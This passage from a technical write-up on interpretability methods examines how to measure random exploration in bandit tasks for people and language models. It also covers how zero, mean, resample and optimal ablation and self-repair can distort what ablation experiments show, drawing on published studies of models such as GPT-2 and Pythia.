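For example, if p is 20%, the two choices should differ 32% of the time. If the payouts on the screen completely determine the choice, the two choices should never differ. The 65 people in the main analysis fell between these extremes. Wang and Wilson estimated that the game determined about 14% of the variability, with a 95% credible interval of 5% to 29%. Up to 86% could be random, though influences outside the game might have determined part of it.

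It is easier to identify why repetitions differ in a language model. Given the same prompt, the model computes the same logits apart from small numerical differences, and a random number generator then picks the token. Suppose an ablated model chooses the worse machine in 20% of games. It might give that machine a probability of 20% in every game, so that two choices in the same game would differ 32% of the time. Or it might choose the worse machine with certainty in a fifth of the games and never in the rest, so that repeated choices in the same game would always match.

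The first pattern is compatible with random exploration, but also with damage that has brought the logits closer together. The second pattern is systematic error. For instance, the model might be choosing the option named "J" regardless of the payouts. Repeating prompts can therefore provide evidence against random exploration but can't establish it.

Coda-Forno and colleagues ran the Horizon Task on language models at a temperature of zero and reported that LLaMA-2-70-chat showed more random exploration than people. The model's answers were deterministic at that temperature, so the variability must have come from differences between the prompts. The model may have been responding to irrelevant details or comparing the payouts badly rather than exploring.

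Wang and Wilson also found that the repeatable and random parts of the noise grew by similar proportions from short to long games. A weaker reward signal would produce this pattern, because both kinds of noise would grow relative to it. They suggest that people may explore at random by reducing the influence of reward on their choices. If so, evidence that an ablation weakened the value signal doesn't rule out a change in exploration. The researcher also needs to know whether the intact network weakens that signal when exploration is more useful, and whether the ablated component helps to weaken it.

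### How the scale changes the horizon effect

Suppose a network chooses between two equally familiar machines by adding Gaussian noise to the difference in reward. The standard deviation of the noise is 4 points in short games and 8 in long games. An ablation adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 6. The variances of independent noise add, so the new standard deviations are √(4² + 6²) = 7.2 in short games and √(8² + 6²) = 10 in long games.

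A different ablation might halve only the value signal, which would double the fitted noise to 8 and 16. The table compares the three networks, including how often each one picks the worse machine when the machines' averages differ by 8 points.

| Network | Noise, short games | Noise, long games | Ratio of noise | Difference in variance | Worse choices, short games | Worse choices, long games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
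| Intact | 4 | 8 | 2.0 | 48 | 2% | 16% |
| Independent noise added | 7.2 | 10 | 1.4 | 48 | 13% | 21% |
| Value signal halved | 8 | 16 | 2.0 | 192 | 16% | 31% |

Adding noise raises the variance by the same amount in both kinds of game, so the difference in variance stays at 48. But the ratio falls from 2 to 1.4, which makes the network seem to respond less to the horizon. Halving the value signal leaves the ratio at 2 and quadruples the difference in variance. The usual measure of random exploration, the increase in worse choices, falls from 14 to 8 percentage points in the network with added noise, even though the ablation didn't touch the process that responds to the horizon.

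An apparent interaction between ablation and horizon therefore depends on the scale used, although some patterns hold on every scale. If an ablation leaves the noise at 4 in short games and raises it from 8 to 12 in long games, the horizon effect has grown whether it is measured by ratios, variances or rates of worse choices. For other patterns, researchers should choose the scale before running the experiment and report the results for short and long games separately.

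### Other measures of exploration

**Sensitivity to the value gap.** A network with Gaussian noise of 8 points chooses the worse machine 31% of the time when the averages differ by 4 points, and almost never when they differ by 30. A network that picks at random on 30% of trials and otherwise chooses the better machine makes the worse choice 15% of the time at both gaps. A network that has lost all information about value makes the worse choice 50% of the time at both gaps. Plotting the rate of worse choices against the value gap therefore shows what kind of variability an ablation caused, but not whether that variability is useful.

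A network can favour the less familiar machine more in long games only if it tracks how often each machine has been shown and how many choices remain. If the ablated network keeps this preference, called the information bonus, while its choices in equal-information games become more variable, general damage is a less likely explanation for the added variability. If the information bonus disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because either general damage or a specific change in directed exploration could have removed it.

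**Sensitivity to uncertainty.** Exploration is also more valuable when a player knows little about either machine. Zhang and colleagues describe a choice model in which the difference in value between the machines has less influence on choice when total uncertainty is high. If a network's choices become more variable as total uncertainty rises, a constant source of error can't fully explain that variability.

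Random exploration should become less common as a game nears its end. Luo and colleagues found that people's choices became more predictable over the six free choices of a long game. But the last one was still less predictable than the single free choice in a short game, even though neither could inform a later choice. The neural network that made these predictions started from the four forced choices and wasn't given the payouts people received after them, which may explain the difference. Evidence about each machine also builds up during a game, so a researcher testing an ablated network should compare early and late choices with similar value gaps and amounts of evidence.

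**Later reward.** Successful exploration should improve later choices, but a high total reward doesn't show that a network explored. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that almost all of the well-known models they examined outperformed people on the Horizon Task while exploring very little. A more direct test is to have the worse-looking machine pay out an unexpectedly large amount and see whether the network then chooses that machine more often. If it doesn't, its variable choices can't help it learn.

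### Bandit studies of language models

Zhang and colleagues used two tasks of this kind, called bandit tasks, to compare people with models from the ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families. In the ten-round task with two slot machines, models that answered without first reasoning showed more random and less directed exploration than people. Written reasoning generally shifted the models towards directed exploration. With a high level of thinking, o3-mini explored less randomly than people did and favoured uncertain options more.

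The other task had four machines whose average payouts drifted over 300 rounds. Thinking had similar effects in most of the models, but none of them achieved effective directed exploration. People came closest to the reward they would have earned by always choosing the best machine.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how quickly random variation shrank as a model gained experience with an option. They divided the variation by (k + 1)^α, where k is the number of times the model has tried the option. In theory, the best value of α is 0.5. α was close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash, so the variation barely shrank with experience. Thinking raised α from 0.288 to 0.391 in Gemini-2.5-Flash.

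In these results, turning thinking off generally made models explore more at random and less in a directed way. An ablation that disrupted a model's reasoning might have the same effect, and a researcher could then wrongly conclude that the ablated component had restrained random exploration. If random exploration rises while directed exploration and reward fall, the researcher should check whether the model can still reason about the payouts.

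Changing the sampling temperature had much less effect. Zhang and colleagues ran the models without built-in thinking at low, default and high temperatures, and found no systematic change in the fitted parameters. The estimates were uncertain enough that a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Temperature may also have had little effect because the models gave one machine nearly all the probability on most choices. With a logit gap of 10, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the probability of the less likely machine only from 0.005% to 0.13%. The fitted noise would then come mainly from games in which the model gave a high probability to the machine with the lower estimated value. A fitted "temperature" therefore describes behaviour across many games and need not match the sampling temperature.

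Training can raise a model's reward while making it explore less. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen 2.5 models on bandit tasks, using either imitation of UCB or reinforcement learning. The trained models earned about as much as UCB on average, but they were more likely than the original models to stop exploring too early and fail badly. The researchers therefore recommend looking beyond average results, and studies of ablated models should do the same.

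The wording of the task also affects how much models explore. *Semantic Bandits* had three language models choose among three options and varied the options' names. Regret ranged from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. With random strings as names, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.16. When the worst option was named "Highest" and the best was named "Lowest", its regret rose to 0.79. Models also explored more when the rewards were negative than when they were positive.

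An ablation that stopped a model from understanding the option names or noticing minus signs could change how many options it tried. *Semantic Bandits* notes that its measures don't separate directed from random exploration. Neutral names and a mixture of positive and negative rewards would make this kind of mistake easier to detect in an ablation study.

### Token entropy as a proxy for exploration

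Engineers who train language models to reason often use the entropy of the next token as a sign of exploration. In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this entropy while a Qwen model solved maths problems. It was higher at words that connect steps of an argument, such as "because" and "however", in sentences where the model checked its work, and in kinds of reasoning that were rare before training.

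Cheng and colleagues then added a bonus to the advantage used in reinforcement learning, which is positive for each token if the answer turned out better than a baseline and negative if worse. The bonus grew with the token's entropy, up to half the size of the advantage. The trained models wrote longer reasoning and were more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, but they became less uncertain at the connecting words and checks that the method encouraged. Entropy can therefore fall where a model is doing more of what Cheng and colleagues call exploratory reasoning.

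Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that entropy reliably indicated how varied a model's answers were during training, but not how good they were. Entropy's correlation with average accuracy was −0.89 on a coding benchmark and 0.63 on an instruction-following test. On a set of competition mathematics problems, its correlation was −0.13 with average accuracy over 64 attempts and 0.59 with solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts. More varied answers can make at least one success more likely without improving the typical answer. These correlations describe models during training, so we can't infer from them whether extra variety after an ablation would have the same benefit.

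## How do zero, mean and resample ablation change the result?

Zero, mean and resample ablation all remove a component's information about the current prompt, but each puts something different in its place. Ablating the same component can therefore make a network's choices look random under one method and fixed under another. A researcher who uses only one method can't tell how much of the change came from the lost information and how much from the replacement.

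### What each method removes, keeps and adds

Let A(x) be the component's activity on prompt x, and let f(x; a) be the network's output when the researcher sets that activity to a. The intact output is f(x; A(x)). The three common methods are:

- **Zero ablation:** f(x; 0).
- **Mean ablation:** f(x; ā), where ā is the component's average activity over a reference set of prompts.
- **Resample ablation:** f(x; A(x′)), where x′ is another prompt, the donor, which the researcher draws at random from the reference set.

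We can split the component's activity into a constant part and a part that varies with the prompt:

A(x) = ā + d(x)

Zero ablation removes both ā and d(x). Mean ablation removes d(x) and keeps ā. Resample ablation also keeps ā, but it replaces d(x) with d(x′), which carries the donor's evidence. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) note in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that zero ablation is equivalent to deleting the component from the network, and mean ablation to replacing it with a fixed vector added to the residual stream.

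The constant part matters because later layers learned to work with it. Suppose that a head in the casino network writes the number 10 when F is the better machine and 6 when J is, and that each machine is better on half of the prompts. A later layer subtracts 8 and uses the result as the logit of F minus the logit of J. The intact network then chooses the better machine with a probability of 88%. The table shows what happens on a prompt where F is better, along with the average KL divergence of the ablated output from the intact one over both kinds of prompt. (P in the earlier formula is now the intact output and Q the ablated one.)

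| Ablation | Number the head writes | Probability of F | Entropy of one run (nats) | Average KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 88% | 0.37 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.03% | 0.003 | 3.64 |
| Mean | 8 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Resample | 6 or 10 | 12% or 88% | 0.37 | 0.76 |

After zero ablation, the later layer still subtracts 8, so the network gives J a probability near 1 on every prompt. Mean ablation makes the two machines equally likely. Resample ablation leaves the probability of the favored machine unchanged, but half of the time the donor's evidence makes the network favor the wrong machine. A researcher looking for a component that restrains exploration would consider the head a candidate after mean ablation and dismiss it after zero ablation, although the head only carries information about value.

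In earlier work, Macocco and colleagues zeroed positions in the final vector that have extreme values on most inputs. This removed a large constant as well as any information those positions carried about the text. Setting them to their averages instead would keep the constant and remove only the information. This would show which removal changed the predictions.

### Off-distribution states

An off-distribution state is an internal state unlike any that the network produces on ordinary inputs. Training never shaped how later layers respond to such a state, so their response may have nothing to do with the component's function. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. However, zero is an ordinary value for a sparse autoencoder's features, because they are inactive on most tokens. In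 networks trained with dropout, which sets random units to zero during training, later layers also learn to treat zero as a sign that a unit is missing.

The mean can be off-distribution too. The head in the example writes only 6 or 10, so its mean, 8, never occurs on a real prompt. This doesn't matter there because the later layer only subtracts. But suppose the later layer produces a logit gap of 2 whenever the head's number is above 9, and a gap of −2 otherwise. The intact network behaves exactly as before. Mean ablation now produces a gap of −2 on every prompt, so the network chooses J 88% of the time whatever the payouts are. Its entropy stays at 0.37 nats, and the ablation appears to cause a bias towards J, whereas it made the first version of the network choose at random.

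Resampling avoids unnatural values for the component itself, but it can still create an unnatural combination of values across components. One head may carry the donor's evidence that J is better while another still carries the 37-dollar payout from F. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) argues that this problem applies to almost every ablation. A component's activity is usually so closely tied to that of its neighbours that changing it alone gives a combination the network would almost never produce.

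Li and Janson therefore ask how later layers use the replacement, rather than whether the state is off-distribution. They distinguish two ways in which an ablation can harm performance:

1. **Deletion:** the network loses the component's information about the prompt.
2. **Spoofing:** the replacement acts as false information. The network may treat the prompt as if it were a different one, or it may receive conflicting information and respond in a way that it never did in training.

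An off-distribution state needn't involve spoofing, because later layers may treat the replacement and the original in the same way. Spoofing can also occur in a natural state. Li and Janson describe a classifier that relies on one component to tell two inputs apart and always gives the right answer a probability of 100%. Without the component's information, it should give each answer a probability of 50%, which results in a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. If the researcher instead inserts the component's activity from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 100% and the KL divergence is infinite.

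### Optimal ablation

To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's activity with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = argminₐ Eₓ[D(f(x; A(x)) ‖ f(x; a))]

Here Eₓ is the average over the task's prompts, and a* is the single value that keeps the ablated outputs as close as possible to the intact ones. There is no formula for a*, so the researchers start from the mean and adjust the value by gradient descent, the same method that trains the network's weights.

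No replacement that is independent of the prompt can have a lower average divergence than a*, the constant that minimizes it. Zero and the mean are both constants. Resampling uses a different constant for each donor, and its divergence is the average over those constants, which can't be lower than the divergence of the best one. Since all of these methods remove the same information about the prompt, Li and Janson attribute any divergence beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing.

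In the first version of the casino example, the best constant is 8, the same as the mean, and the divergence is 0.33 nats. This is 9% of the divergence under zero ablation and 43% of the divergence under resampling. The mean is the best constant if the output depends linearly on the component's activity and the researcher measures squared error. Language models are far from linear, so the mean and the best constant can differ a lot.

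Li and Janson compared the methods in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification task. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives the apple to someone, and the model should continue with "John". They ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks in turn. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which takes the activity from a copy of the prompt with different names. This keeps most of the prompt's information and so causes less conflict, but researchers have to design suitable copies for every task.

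| Method | Average KL divergence (nats) | Optimal ablation's divergence as a share of this method's, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, lost information thus explains at most 11% of the effect of zero ablation, 33% of the effect of mean ablation and 18% of the effect of resampling. Li and Janson attribute the rest to spoofing. Zero ablation also had a low rank correlation with counterfactual ablation, so the two methods often gave different components as the most important.

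These figures come from one small model and one task, and they describe the total change in the output rather than the change in entropy. We can't conclude that 89% of a rise in entropy after zero ablation comes from spoofing, because spoofing can also lower entropy, as it does in the casino example.

Optimal ablation doesn't always remove spoofing either. In the second version of the casino network, every constant produces a gap of either 2 or −2, so no constant can represent "no information". The lowest divergence any constant achieves is 0.76 nats, while a network that chose at random would have only 0.33. The result of optimal ablation is therefore an upper limit on the harm done by losing the information.

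### Pooling runs with different donors

Resample ablation can make a network's choices look random even if the network is nearly certain on every run. Suppose the ablated network chooses F with 95% probability with one donor and 5% probability with another. Each run has an entropy of 0.20 nats. If the researcher pools the choices from both runs, F and J each account for half of them, and the pooled entropy is 0.69 nats.

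The following identity separates the two sources of variability:

H(p̄) = (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ) + (1/K) Σₖ D(pₖ ‖ p̄)

Here pₖ is the network's output with donor k, K is the number of donors, and p̄ is the average of the K outputs. The entropy of p̄ equals the average entropy of the K outputs plus their average divergence from p̄. In the example, 0.69 = 0.20 + 0.49, so most of the apparent randomness comes from the researcher's random choice of donor.

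The divergence term is never negative, so the entropy of pooled choices is at least as high as the average entropy of the runs. The two are equal only if the donor makes no difference to the output. Averaging the logits instead of the probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because the logit gaps in the two runs are about 2.9 and −2.9, which average to zero and again give 50:50.

To test whether an ablation made the network less certain, a researcher should compute the entropy separately for each prompt and donor, then average the results. They should also report the divergence between donors, because a high value shows that the component carries evidence that affects the network's choices. In the example, the high divergence suggests that the component influences which machine the network prefers, but it gives no reason to think that the component controls how variable the choices are.

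If the researcher can see the model's choices but not its probabilities, they can repeat each prompt with the same donor. In the example, two choices differ 9.5% of the time when they share a donor and 50% of the time when each uses a new donor. With only one choice per donor, the researcher can't tell whether choices vary because the donor changed or because the model chooses randomly even with a fixed donor.

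Even the average entropy of single runs can rise for reasons unrelated to exploration. In the earlier example of lost evidence, a head supplied half of a logit gap of 3. If a donor favours F equally strongly, the gap stays at 3 and the entropy at 0.19 nats. If the donor favours J equally strongly, the head's contribution cancels the remaining evidence, so the gap falls to zero and the entropy rises to 0.69 nats. With equal numbers of both kinds of donor, the average entropy rises to 0.44 nats because the evidence conflicts in half the runs.

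### Choosing the reference set

The mean and the donor activations both come from a reference set. In a bandit task, the choice of reference set determines which information the ablation removes, and there are at least three reasonable choices.

**Other histories from the same task.** A mean over games with other payouts removes the component's information about the payouts in the current game but keeps what the games have in common, such as the fact that there are two machines and that the answer should be F or J. Each machine should be the better one in half of the reference games. If F is better in 80% of them, the mean in the first casino example is 9.2 rather than 8, and the ablated network chooses F with a probability of 77% on every prompt. Optimal ablation would give F a probability of 73% if the researcher used the same games to find the constant.

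The result of mean ablation can depend on whether the mean covers games with different numbers of choices left. A component that restrains exploration might have one activity level in all short games and another in all long ones. Replacing its activity with the mean over short games would then leave the restraint in place in short games, and the ablation would seem to have no effect there. A mean over both kinds of game would instead set the activity to an intermediate level. We would then expect choices to become more variable in short games and less variable in long games, which is easier to distinguish from nonspecific damage than a general increase in variability.

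Shuffling the four payouts in the original casino prompt (15 and 11 dollars from J, 37 and 28 from F) removes the link between payouts and machines but keeps the total, the range and the number of times each machine has paid out. This is a fairly precise test of whether a component carries relative value, because a component that compares the machines would lose its information, while one that tracks how much the casino pays overall might hardly change.

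A single shuffled prompt is a less reliable donor than the average over all the shuffles. There are six ways to divide the four payouts between the machines, and F still has the higher average in three of them, so F is also the right answer for half of the possible donors. The replacement also depends on the current prompt, because it comes from the same payouts. Li and Janson call this a partial ablation because the replacement may still contain useful information about the prompt.

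Replacing a component's output with its mean over unrelated text, such as encyclopedia articles, removes information about the task as well as the payouts. The network may then lack a strong signal to name a machine, so entropy over the whole vocabulary could rise even if the network still compared the machines correctly. A component that mainly helps the network recognise a gambling task would look much more important than if the mean were taken over other games.

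Mean ablation can also leak information through prompt length. Researchers often compute a separate mean for each position in the text because a component may behave differently at the start of a prompt than at the end. If only one reference prompt is long enough to reach a position, the "mean" there is that prompt's own activity. Li and Janson avoided this by using one shared mean for all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. Bandit prompts are especially prone to this problem because they usually get longer with every round.

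### When the baseline changes the conclusion

García-Carrasco and colleagues found a large difference between zero and mean ablation when they pruned GPT-2 Small for the task of completing acronyms such as "CEO". Their method ablates one component at a time, starting at the last layer, and permanently removes the component if ablating it raises the KL divergence from the original model's output by less than a chosen threshold.

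Zero ablation could shrink the model by only about 20% before its accuracy fell rapidly to zero. Mean ablation shrank it by 33%, removing all but two of its attention heads, and the model still answered every validation question correctly. A researcher who had used only zero ablation would have concluded that the task depends on many more heads. The mean-ablation result suggests that most heads contribute only a constant to this task. That constant may still matter, since a mean over acronym prompts could encode that the next token should be a capital letter.

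The baseline can also change how complete an explanation of a network seems. Researchers had identified by hand the circuits, or sets of connected components, that GPT-2 Small uses for indirect object identification and for a year-comparison task. Li and Janson ablated everything outside these circuits and measured how far the output moved from the intact model's. They then searched automatically for better circuits.

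Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, the search found circuits with fewer connections than the hand-found ones, and their divergence was 84% to 85% lower on the first task and 70% to 84% lower on the second. By these measures, the hand-found circuits explained the model poorly. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had a divergence only 29% and 42% lower. Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation, because the hand-found circuits came from detailed studies of the model. Their argument is only as strong as those studies, but the results do show that the hand-found circuits' scores depended on the ablation method.

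Li and Janson also looked for the layers of GPT-2 XL that recall facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They hid the subject of the sentence from the model, then restored the normal activity of a few layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability of the right answer came back. When they hid the subject with random noise, as earlier researchers had done, restoring five attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2%. When they hid it with an optimal constant, the maximum was 42.6%. The average for a group of middle layers was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. Noise therefore made the recall of facts seem more widely spread across the network than the constant did.

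### When the baseline makes little difference

Li and Subramani studied the circuits that five language models use for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. They mainly used zero ablation but repeated their experiments with mean ablation. They took the means over altered versions of the target task's prompts, in which the right answer was different.

For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, zero and mean ablation agreed closely. The accuracy drops under the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97 across pairs of tasks, with either of the two methods the researchers used to find circuits. They also calculated a specificity gap, which is how much more accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit rather than other tasks' circuits. With one circuit-finding method, the average gap was 0.7 percentage points under zero ablation and 1.6 under mean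 ablation. With the other, it was 5.4 and 6.9 points. The main conclusion, that these circuits are not very specific to their tasks, was the same in every case.

Results for individual models were less stable. With the first circuit-finding method, the gap for Llama 3.2 3B changed from −0.6 to 2.9 points, while the gap for Qwen3 4B fell from 2.7 to 0.4. Types of ablation that agree on a large effect averaged over several models can therefore still disagree on a small effect in one of them. A rise in entropy after ablating a single head may well be such a small effect.

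### What agreement across baselines shows

If an effect appears under zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation, it is unlikely to come from an unusual property of one replacement value. Agreement between zero and mean ablation also suggests that the effect doesn't come from losing the constant part of the component's activity. If the effect persists under optimal ablation, lost information is a more likely cause than spoofing, although some spoofing may remain.

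Results that differ between ablation methods are harder to interpret. If entropy rises under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, setting the component's output to zero may have disrupted later layers. Alternatively, the component may restrain exploration by a constant amount across the reference set, and mean ablation would preserve that restraint. Repeating the mean ablation with a reference set that includes games of different lengths can help distinguish these explanations.

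Agreement between the four methods does not rule out damage, because they all remove the component's evidence about the current prompt. For example, the head discussed earlier supplies half of a logit gap of 3. If its contribution averages zero over a balanced set of games, zero, mean and optimal ablation all raise the entropy to 0.48 nats, and resample ablation raises the average entropy of single runs to 0.44. The results are close even though the head only carries information about payouts. Agreement is even weaker evidence against damage if the baselines differ mainly in how strongly they disturb the same later layers.

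Li and Subramani's experiments show the same thing in real models. Zero and mean ablation reduced accuracy on each task by similar amounts, even though ablating an unrelated task's circuit often did about as much harm as ablating the task's own.

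## How does self-repair distort what an ablation shows?

When a researcher ablates part of a language model, later parts often change their output in ways that partly make up for the loss. Because of this self-repair, the change in the model's output reflects both the damage and the response to it. A large loss may therefore change the model's output only slightly, and some ablations strengthen the answer that the ablated part supported.

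The best-documented case is GPT-2 Small doing indirect object identification, the task of choosing which of two names completes a sentence. Three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the margin by which the right name's logit exceeded the other name's. In the intact model the margin was 2.57. The three heads directly contributed 2.52 to it, and other components added to or subtracted from it. Ablating all three heads lowered the margin by only 0.28.

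Eight other heads, the backup name movers, raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. The remaining 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39, so they supplied about as much of the repair as the documented backups. Ablating the eight backups while the name movers were intact also had little effect, lowering the margin by 0.30. But ablating all 11 heads together lowered it by 1.30, 1.9 times the sum of the drops from ablating each head separately (0.67).

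### From the Hydra effect to noisy repair

A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to a logit, and its total effect also includes what later components do with that output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the two in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model recalling facts, such as which sport a person plays. They expected ablation to lower the logit by at least the direct effect, because it could also disrupt later layers, but for most layers and prompts the logit fell by less.

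In the examples in *The Hydra Effect*, ablating one attention layer caused a later one to raise the answer's logit more. The effect is named after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which lowered the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation. The model was trained without dropout, so training with missing units can't explain the repair.

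Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this work to single heads and ordinary text. They defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 loses all of it and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

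Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the ablation improved the prediction. They concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all of this and identified two contributors.

One is the final normalisation. If S is the number that divides the residual stream in the intact model and S′ is the number after the ablation, then for a head with no other effect on later components,

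Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and the ablation shortens the stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of the repair of direct effects. In one head of Pythia-160M that showed the effect well, the scale changed in the repairing direction on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

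The other contributor is a small set of MLP neurons that erase part of what earlier components have written. When an ablation removes the earlier output, these neurons erase less. Different neurons do this on different prompts, which may partly explain why repair is so uneven.

### Do backups switch on, or do they respond all the time?

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant, doing little until the primary heads fail. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead that the compensating components already respond to the signal in the intact model, usually by opposing it, and that ablation only releases this opposition. An ordinary ablation can't settle this because it compares only two states. A component that switches on at some threshold and one that responds in proportion to the lost signal could give the same two readings.

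Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the strength of the signal. They take two prompts that differ only in which answer is right, and place any replacement value v on a scale that they call the dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the component's average activity on the two prompts, and Δ is its activity on the partner prompt minus its activity on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 gives the component the signal for the opposite answer.

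Ordinary ablations give different doses for the casino head, which writes 10 when F is better and 6 when J is better. On a prompt where F is better, m is 8 and Δ is −4. Mean ablation has a dose of 0, and resample ablation has a dose of 1 or −1, depending on the donor. Zero ablation has a dose of −4, so it reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. On a prompt where J is better, zero ablation has a dose of 4. These two doses are why the network chose J on every prompt after zero ablation. In real models too, the data determine the dose, which differs from one pair of prompts to the next.

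Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much a later component r contributes to the right answer at each dose. They gave r the activity it would have on the partner prompt at the corresponding dose and recorded how far the margin fell. They propose a linear law:

E(λ) = own + γλ

E is r's contribution, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal under study, and γ is a fixed slope. They call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. For example, if own is 0.2 and γ is −0.5, the component contributes −0.3 in the intact model and 0.2 when the dose is 0. It appears to switch from opposing the answer to supporting it, although its response rule hasn't changed.

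The researchers tested the law on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer, and the researchers varied the dose in those neurons. Of 81 later directions (neurons and other directions in the components' output), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and of these 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. In GPT-2 Small's name-moving circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

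These results are narrower than the paper's title. The main experiments cover one task, with the answer read at a single token. The researchers chose the 81 directions because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold elsewhere. The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, where many smooth curves would resemble a line. The response levels off past a dose of −1, so the law doesn't cover strong zero ablations like the one in the casino network. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) studied the related problem of recovery from corrupted prompts. It also found that a linear approximation became less accurate as the disturbance grew, especially where the model failed to recover.

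The two accounts are closer than they first appear. Gong and colleagues illustrate perfect dormancy with a small formula in which the network's support for the answer is

q + (1 − q)a

The primary path contributes q, which is 1 when the path is intact and 0 when it is gone, and a is the backup's activity. When a is 1, the backup contributes 1 − q, so it adds nothing before the ablation and replaces the full lost contribution afterward. If q can also take values between 0 and 1, the backup's contribution falls linearly as q rises. A backup that is completely dormant while the primary path is intact can therefore follow the linear law.

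A threshold would be evidence against the law, but Gong and colleagues' own data show no sign of one. When they scaled down the three name movers in steps of a quarter, the size of the backups' output rose almost evenly, to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times its intact value. The further loss from also ablating a backup rose just as evenly, from 0.047 to 0.104. The backups in this circuit therefore seem to respond continuously. They also contributed positively to the margin before any ablation, so if they are counterweights, they oppose changes in the name movers' signal without working against the correct answer.

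### Several channels of repair

Even if each component responds linearly, repair can reach the output by different routes. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated these routes in the same name task while studying why compression harms large models more than small ones. They ablated retrieval heads, which bring the right name to the output, and divided the result as follows:

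H = D − R − B − N

D, the deficit, is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lost. H, the harm, is the fall in the margin. R is the release of copy suppression. Copy-suppression heads attend to the name the model is about to predict and lower its logit, but they lower it less when the signal for that name weakens. B is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalisation.

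In GPT-2 XL, ablating ten retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Released suppression contributed 0.32 and the other components contributed 0.51. The balance was very different in the Pythia models, which all trained on the same text in the same order. The table gives the results in logits for ablations of similar strength and divides B between attention heads and MLP layers.

| Model | Deficit | Released suppression | Other attention heads | MLP layers | Normalisation | Harm |
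|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

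Repair overshot in the three smallest models, so the average margin was higher after the ablation than before. In the largest model, about two-thirds of the deficit reached the output. Repair came mainly from released suppression in the smallest model and from other attention heads in the next two, so a researcher can't assume that a mechanism found in one model will dominate in the next larger or smaller one.

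Copy-suppression heads fit Ahmad and colleagues' account because they push against the answer in the intact model and push against it less when its signal weakens. Backup heads fit less clearly. When Gupta and colleagues hid the retrieval heads' output from selected backup heads only, the backups' average contribution barely changed or fell slightly, so their response to full ablation must depend on wider changes in the network. A linear law could still hold, since the signal may reach the backups through intermediate components. But Ahmad and colleagues also predict the size of a slope from how well two components' weights align, and that measure covers only the direct route.

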